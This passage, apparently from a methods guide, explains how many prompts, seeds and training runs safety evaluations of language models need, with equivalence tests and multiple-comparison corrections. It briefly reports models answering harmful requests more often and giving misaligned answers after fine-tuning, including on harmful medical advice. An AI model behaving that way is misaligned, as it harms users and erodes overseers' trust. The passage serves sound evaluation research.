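If we looked only at harmful answers, we would choose the last version, which has lost nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning. The most accurate SafeLoRA version achieves most of the same reduction in harmful answers while losing less than one point of accuracy. The result also depends on the safety test, since Llama fine-tuned on these problems was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

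### How many prompts

A test at the 5 percent level finds a difference 5 percent of the time when none exists. Its power is the probability that it finds a difference that does exist. To compare two models with refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

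For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Detecting a fall in refusal from 90 to 87 percent therefore takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.090+0.113)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

prompts per model. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

Giving both models the same prompts is more efficient, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and this variation cancels out when we subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt. The formula becomes

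$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference on one prompt and $\delta$ is the average difference to be detected. Suppose only the first model refuses on 5 percent of prompts, only the second refuses on 2 percent, and they agree on the rest. The variance is then $0.07 - 0.03^2 = 0.069$, and about 600 prompts are enough. In Miller's own example, the variance is 1/9 and detecting three points takes 969 questions.

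Six paraphrases of one request provide less information than six different requests. Miller found that accounting for this kind of overlap tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Researchers should therefore count groups of related prompts, not individual prompts, when planning an experiment.

### How many training runs

To show that a training term caused a difference between two models, researchers need to know how much models vary when the term stays the same. Testing the two models on more prompts can't measure that variation, even with unlimited prompts, because it only shows how those two models differ. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that repeatedly resampling the test questions, a common way to calculate uncertainty, also misses this variation because the trained models stay fixed.

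If the refusal rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs needed at each setting is

$$r = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ points and $\delta = 3$ points, this gives $2 \times 2.8^2 \times 4/9 \approx 7$ runs per setting, or 14 in total to compare a coefficient with zero. This count is for researchers who already know $\sigma$. If they estimate it from the same runs, they need eight or nine per setting.

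A limited number of prompts adds noise to each run's score. If we replace $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2 + v/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ at the two refusal rates, we get these numbers for the same example:

| Prompts per run | Runs per setting |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25 |
| 300 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 9 |
| 1,770 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 7 |

These figures are somewhat conservative because they leave out the benefit of using the same prompts for every run. By this estimate, going from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduces the number of training runs needed by many, but going beyond 1,770 reduces it by at most one.

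Pairing runs can reduce the number further. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two sets of safety labels by training with both under each of five seeds. The researchers then calculated the average difference within pairs and its 95 percent interval:

$$\bar d \pm 2.776\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the five differences. If it were 2 points, the interval would extend about 2.5 points either way.

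Pairing works well when both runs start from the same pretrained model, but using the same seed for two separate pretraining runs may not help much. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a pretraining run with its original seed and data. After identical safety training, the new models were only slightly more similar to the original than models pretrained with a different seed were. Tiny numerical differences between GPU computations can make runs diverge even when every setting is the same.

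Researchers should account for uncertainty from both training runs and test items. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT with 25 seeds and developed a method that resamples both seeds and test items. In one experiment, they compared two ways of training on text with swapped gender pronouns, using a bias test with 60 occupations. The difference looked convincing when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005), borderline with only the occupations (p = 0.053), and could easily have been chance with both (p = 0.132).

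### Measured variation between seeds

The assumed standard deviation of 2 points is optimistic for some safety tests. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models with a billion weights each. They used 25 datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two post-training seeds per pretrained model. A single model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 points. With that much variation, detecting a three-point difference would take about 21 runs per setting.

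In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows both studies' results and the gender-bias scores from Sellam and colleagues.

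| Study | Behavior | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Failure to refuse harmful requests | Standard deviation of 3.4 points |
| Fraser and colleagues | Harmful requests answered | 73 to 82%, in the most variable case |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Up to 2.3 points |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Refusal of harmless requests | Up to 8.0 points |
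| Sellam and colleagues | Correlation between pronoun choices and women's share of an occupation | 0.1 to 0.7 |

When an experiment has one run per setting, two results have to differ by about 2.8 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 percent level. That is 5.5 points if the standard deviation is 2 and 9.5 points if it is 3.4. Kaczér and colleagues used single runs, but their KL penalty reduced misaligned answers on the legal data from 25 to 2 percent, a change far larger than either threshold. The changes of one or two points that they found with the feature-distance penalty could easily be chance.

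The same reasoning applies to refusal after ordinary fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning substantially increased harmful answers with every seed, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect but given a poor estimate of its size. Cao and colleagues found that in 4 of 40 combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset, the seed alone determined whether compliance rose by at least ten points.

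Han and colleagues' safety test used 100 prompts. If we treat it as a comparison of two refusal rates on separate sets of prompts, it could reliably detect a fall from 90 to 75 percent but not a fall of a few percentage points. Their evidence is somewhat stronger than this suggests because they compared many weight decay settings, and a consistent trend across settings is less likely to be chance than a difference between two settings.

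The BERT results show that comparing bias between single models can mislead. Webster and colleagues reported that more dropout lowered the gender correlation from 0.37 to 0.10, but both scores are within the range that Sellam and colleagues got just by changing the seed. The comparison isn't exact, because the dropout study used a larger BERT and started from an existing model, which should reduce the variation. Accuracy in the Sellam study varied much less, with a mean of 62.6 percent and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed how much bias varied.

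Sellam and colleagues showed that enough seeds can reveal an effect despite this variation. They trained each of their 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns. The models' scores before and after this training overlapped, but the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). As in the dropout studies, the original models did not get the extra steps, so the additional training itself may explain part of the fall.

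Some variation in scores comes from the test, not the models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Bias scores varied widely, which they attribute mainly to small or poor-quality tests, so better test questions might help more than extra training runs. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, had sudden jumps in loss and unusual accuracy. Researchers should decide in advance how to treat such runs, because excluding them after seeing the results could create or remove an apparent effect.

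There is less evidence on honesty. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) found that the rate of honest answers from edited models varied by 0.8 to 4.6 points when the researchers sampled new answers and changed nothing else. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports truthfulness scores of 66, 67 and 69 percent for one model tested three times on 100 questions. Neither study retrained its models with different seeds, so these figures exclude variation from training. Li and colleagues found a 14-point fall on TruthfulQA without a KL penalty, which is much larger than this testing noise, but repeated training runs are needed to show how precise that figure is.

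Refusal tests have the same kind of noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave models the same requests at temperature zero, a setting meant to make their answers repeatable. The recorded decision to refuse or comply still changed for 5 to 12 percent of the requests, partly because the model that judged the answers was inconsistent. Researchers can measure this noise with a null test, which compares a model with itself. Kaplan ran null tests on 40 models and configurations, and the self-interest test showed a significant difference in two of them, as a 5 percent error rate predicts. For a training term, a more demanding null test would compare two groups of runs with the same coefficient but different seeds.

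### Correcting for many metrics

Reporting every metric makes false alarms more likely. Testing four coefficients on five metrics, for example, requires 20 comparisons. If the term has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64$ percent.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With $m$ tests, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, accepting each result until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. Researchers find the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, then accept that result and all those ranked before it.

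| Metric | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Sycophancy | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Gender bias | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Memorization | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In this invented example, only the two refusal results are significant under Holm's method, while every result except memorization is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method is better for supporting a firm claim that a term changes a particular behavior, and Benjamini–Hochberg for a first search, where missing a harmful effect may be worse than investigating a false alarm.

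*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to all the comparisons, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out. However, correction requires more runs. With ten metrics, the strictest Holm threshold raises the number of runs per setting in the earlier example from seven to twelve. Researchers can limit this increase by naming one or two main metrics in advance and treating the rest as leads for a later test.

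### Showing that a term has no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a term is harmless. Suppose a developer trains three models with the term and three without it. Refusal is 3 points lower with the term, and the standard deviation is 2 points. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points, so the result isn't significant, but a serious fall in refusal is still quite possible.

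To claim that there is no important effect, the developer needs an equivalence test. They first choose a margin $\Delta$, which should be the smallest change that matters. They then calculate the 90 percent interval

$$\hat\delta \pm t_{0.95}\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the observed difference, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, $r$ is the number of runs per setting, and $t_{0.95}$ comes from Student's t distribution. If the whole interval is between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, they can claim equivalence at the 5 percent level. A 90 percent interval is correct here because the method tests for a fall and a rise separately, each at 5 percent.

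With nine runs per setting and a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval extends 1.6 points either way. An observed difference of half a point would then rule out an effect of 3 points. With three runs per setting, the interval extends 3.5 points either way, so the experiment couldn't establish equivalence within 3 points even if the observed difference were zero.

An equivalence result applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice that was 75 percent harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 percentage points less often than a model trained on correct advice, and the 95 percent interval for the difference (−3.2 to 1.4 points) was well within Kaplan's 5-point margin. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A developer who tested only the default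 setting, with reasoning on, would have declared the two models equivalent and missed the gap that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

### Cheaper designs

Pretraining enough models can take a great deal of compute. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Comparing just two settings, with fourteen such runs in total, would take about 210,000 GPU-hours.

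Developers can test more coefficients and seeds with small models, but these models may lack the behavior being studied. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added the same math problems to the pretraining data of models of several sizes. The problems improved reasoning in models with at least 546 million weights but not in one with 179 million. The effect of leaked test questions also grew with model size. A developer who finds no effect in a small model should test at least two larger sizes before assuming the result holds for a model hundreds of times bigger.

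Researchers can also train copies of one partly trained model with different coefficients, much as Lu and colleagues trained copies of one on different text. This removes the variation between pretraining runs. In the 150 models from Chang and colleagues, differences between pretrained models accounted for 32 percent of the variance in refusal, post-training seeds for 19 percent, and the dataset for the rest. If a term's effect were the same for every pretrained model, using the same one for all runs would cut the standard deviation from 3.4 to about 2 points, and the number of runs needed from 21 to about 8.

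But copies of one model can't show whether the effect would appear in another. They also share the training before the split, which a new coefficient can't quickly undo because its contribution to the weights fades slowly at the usual weight decay. Lu and colleagues found that the effect of their 500 million tokens almost disappeared when they started from a model that had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. A short experiment late in training can therefore miss an effect that the same term would have if used from the start.

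Bordt and Pawelczyk reduce the cost differently, by combining many experiments in a single pretraining run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8 percent of the data for ten experiments on subjects such as memorization, forgetting and data poisoning. They reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. The model answered 55.2 percent of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.5 percent for a model trained without the experiments.

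This works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Formally, the result $Y_i$ of experiment $i$ must have the same distribution whether it runs alone or with any set $T$ of the others:

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

To check for interactions between experiments with little compute, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment, and measured the results of all the others. They found no significant interactions among their experiments. The same check did detect interactions between ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version by 6.2 points. They warn that experiments on similar behaviors may interfere with each other, which would be a problem when testing, for example, both refusal and sycophancy.

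A single training run can't compare different settings of a term that acts on the whole run. Weight decay shrinks the same weights whatever text the model is reading, so researchers can't use a decay of 0.1 for half the documents and 1.0 for the other half. They could use a single run to test a term that applies to individual documents, such as the Goldfish loss, by applying it to some planted passages and not others.

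For weight decay, developers could combine the two approaches by pretraining separate models at each decay setting and planting several secrets in each model's training data to test memorization. Each model would still count as one run, however many secrets it contained, because those secrets would all share the same training seed.

### What internal representations add

Comparing models' internal activations can reveal changes that a behavioral test misses. In Kaplan's experiment, with reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90 percent of the training data were harmful. Its activations, measured with reasoning off, shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. These shifts matched the model's behavior with reasoning off, so they could have prompted a developer to test that setting.

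Internal measurements can also give an earlier warning. Cao and colleagues tracked models whose refusals weakened during 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. After 25 steps, the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured just before the answer, had halved and was close to its final level, while compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 points out of an eventual 22. Developers could use such a measurement to choose which runs to test more thoroughly.

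But a change in activations may not matter, and measuring activations can also miss a real problem. In the models with weakened refusals, activations at the end of the request moved by about half the distance between typical harmful and harmless requests, but the two kinds were still separated. A developer who measured only that separation would have wrongly concluded that the models were still safe.

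Comparing models from separate pretraining runs is even harder, because the same neuron or direction may represent different things in each. Researchers can fit a new probe to each model, but a probe can't show whether the model acts on the information the probe detects. To find out whether a coefficient makes a model answer harmful requests more often, they have to give the model harmful requests and count how many it answers.
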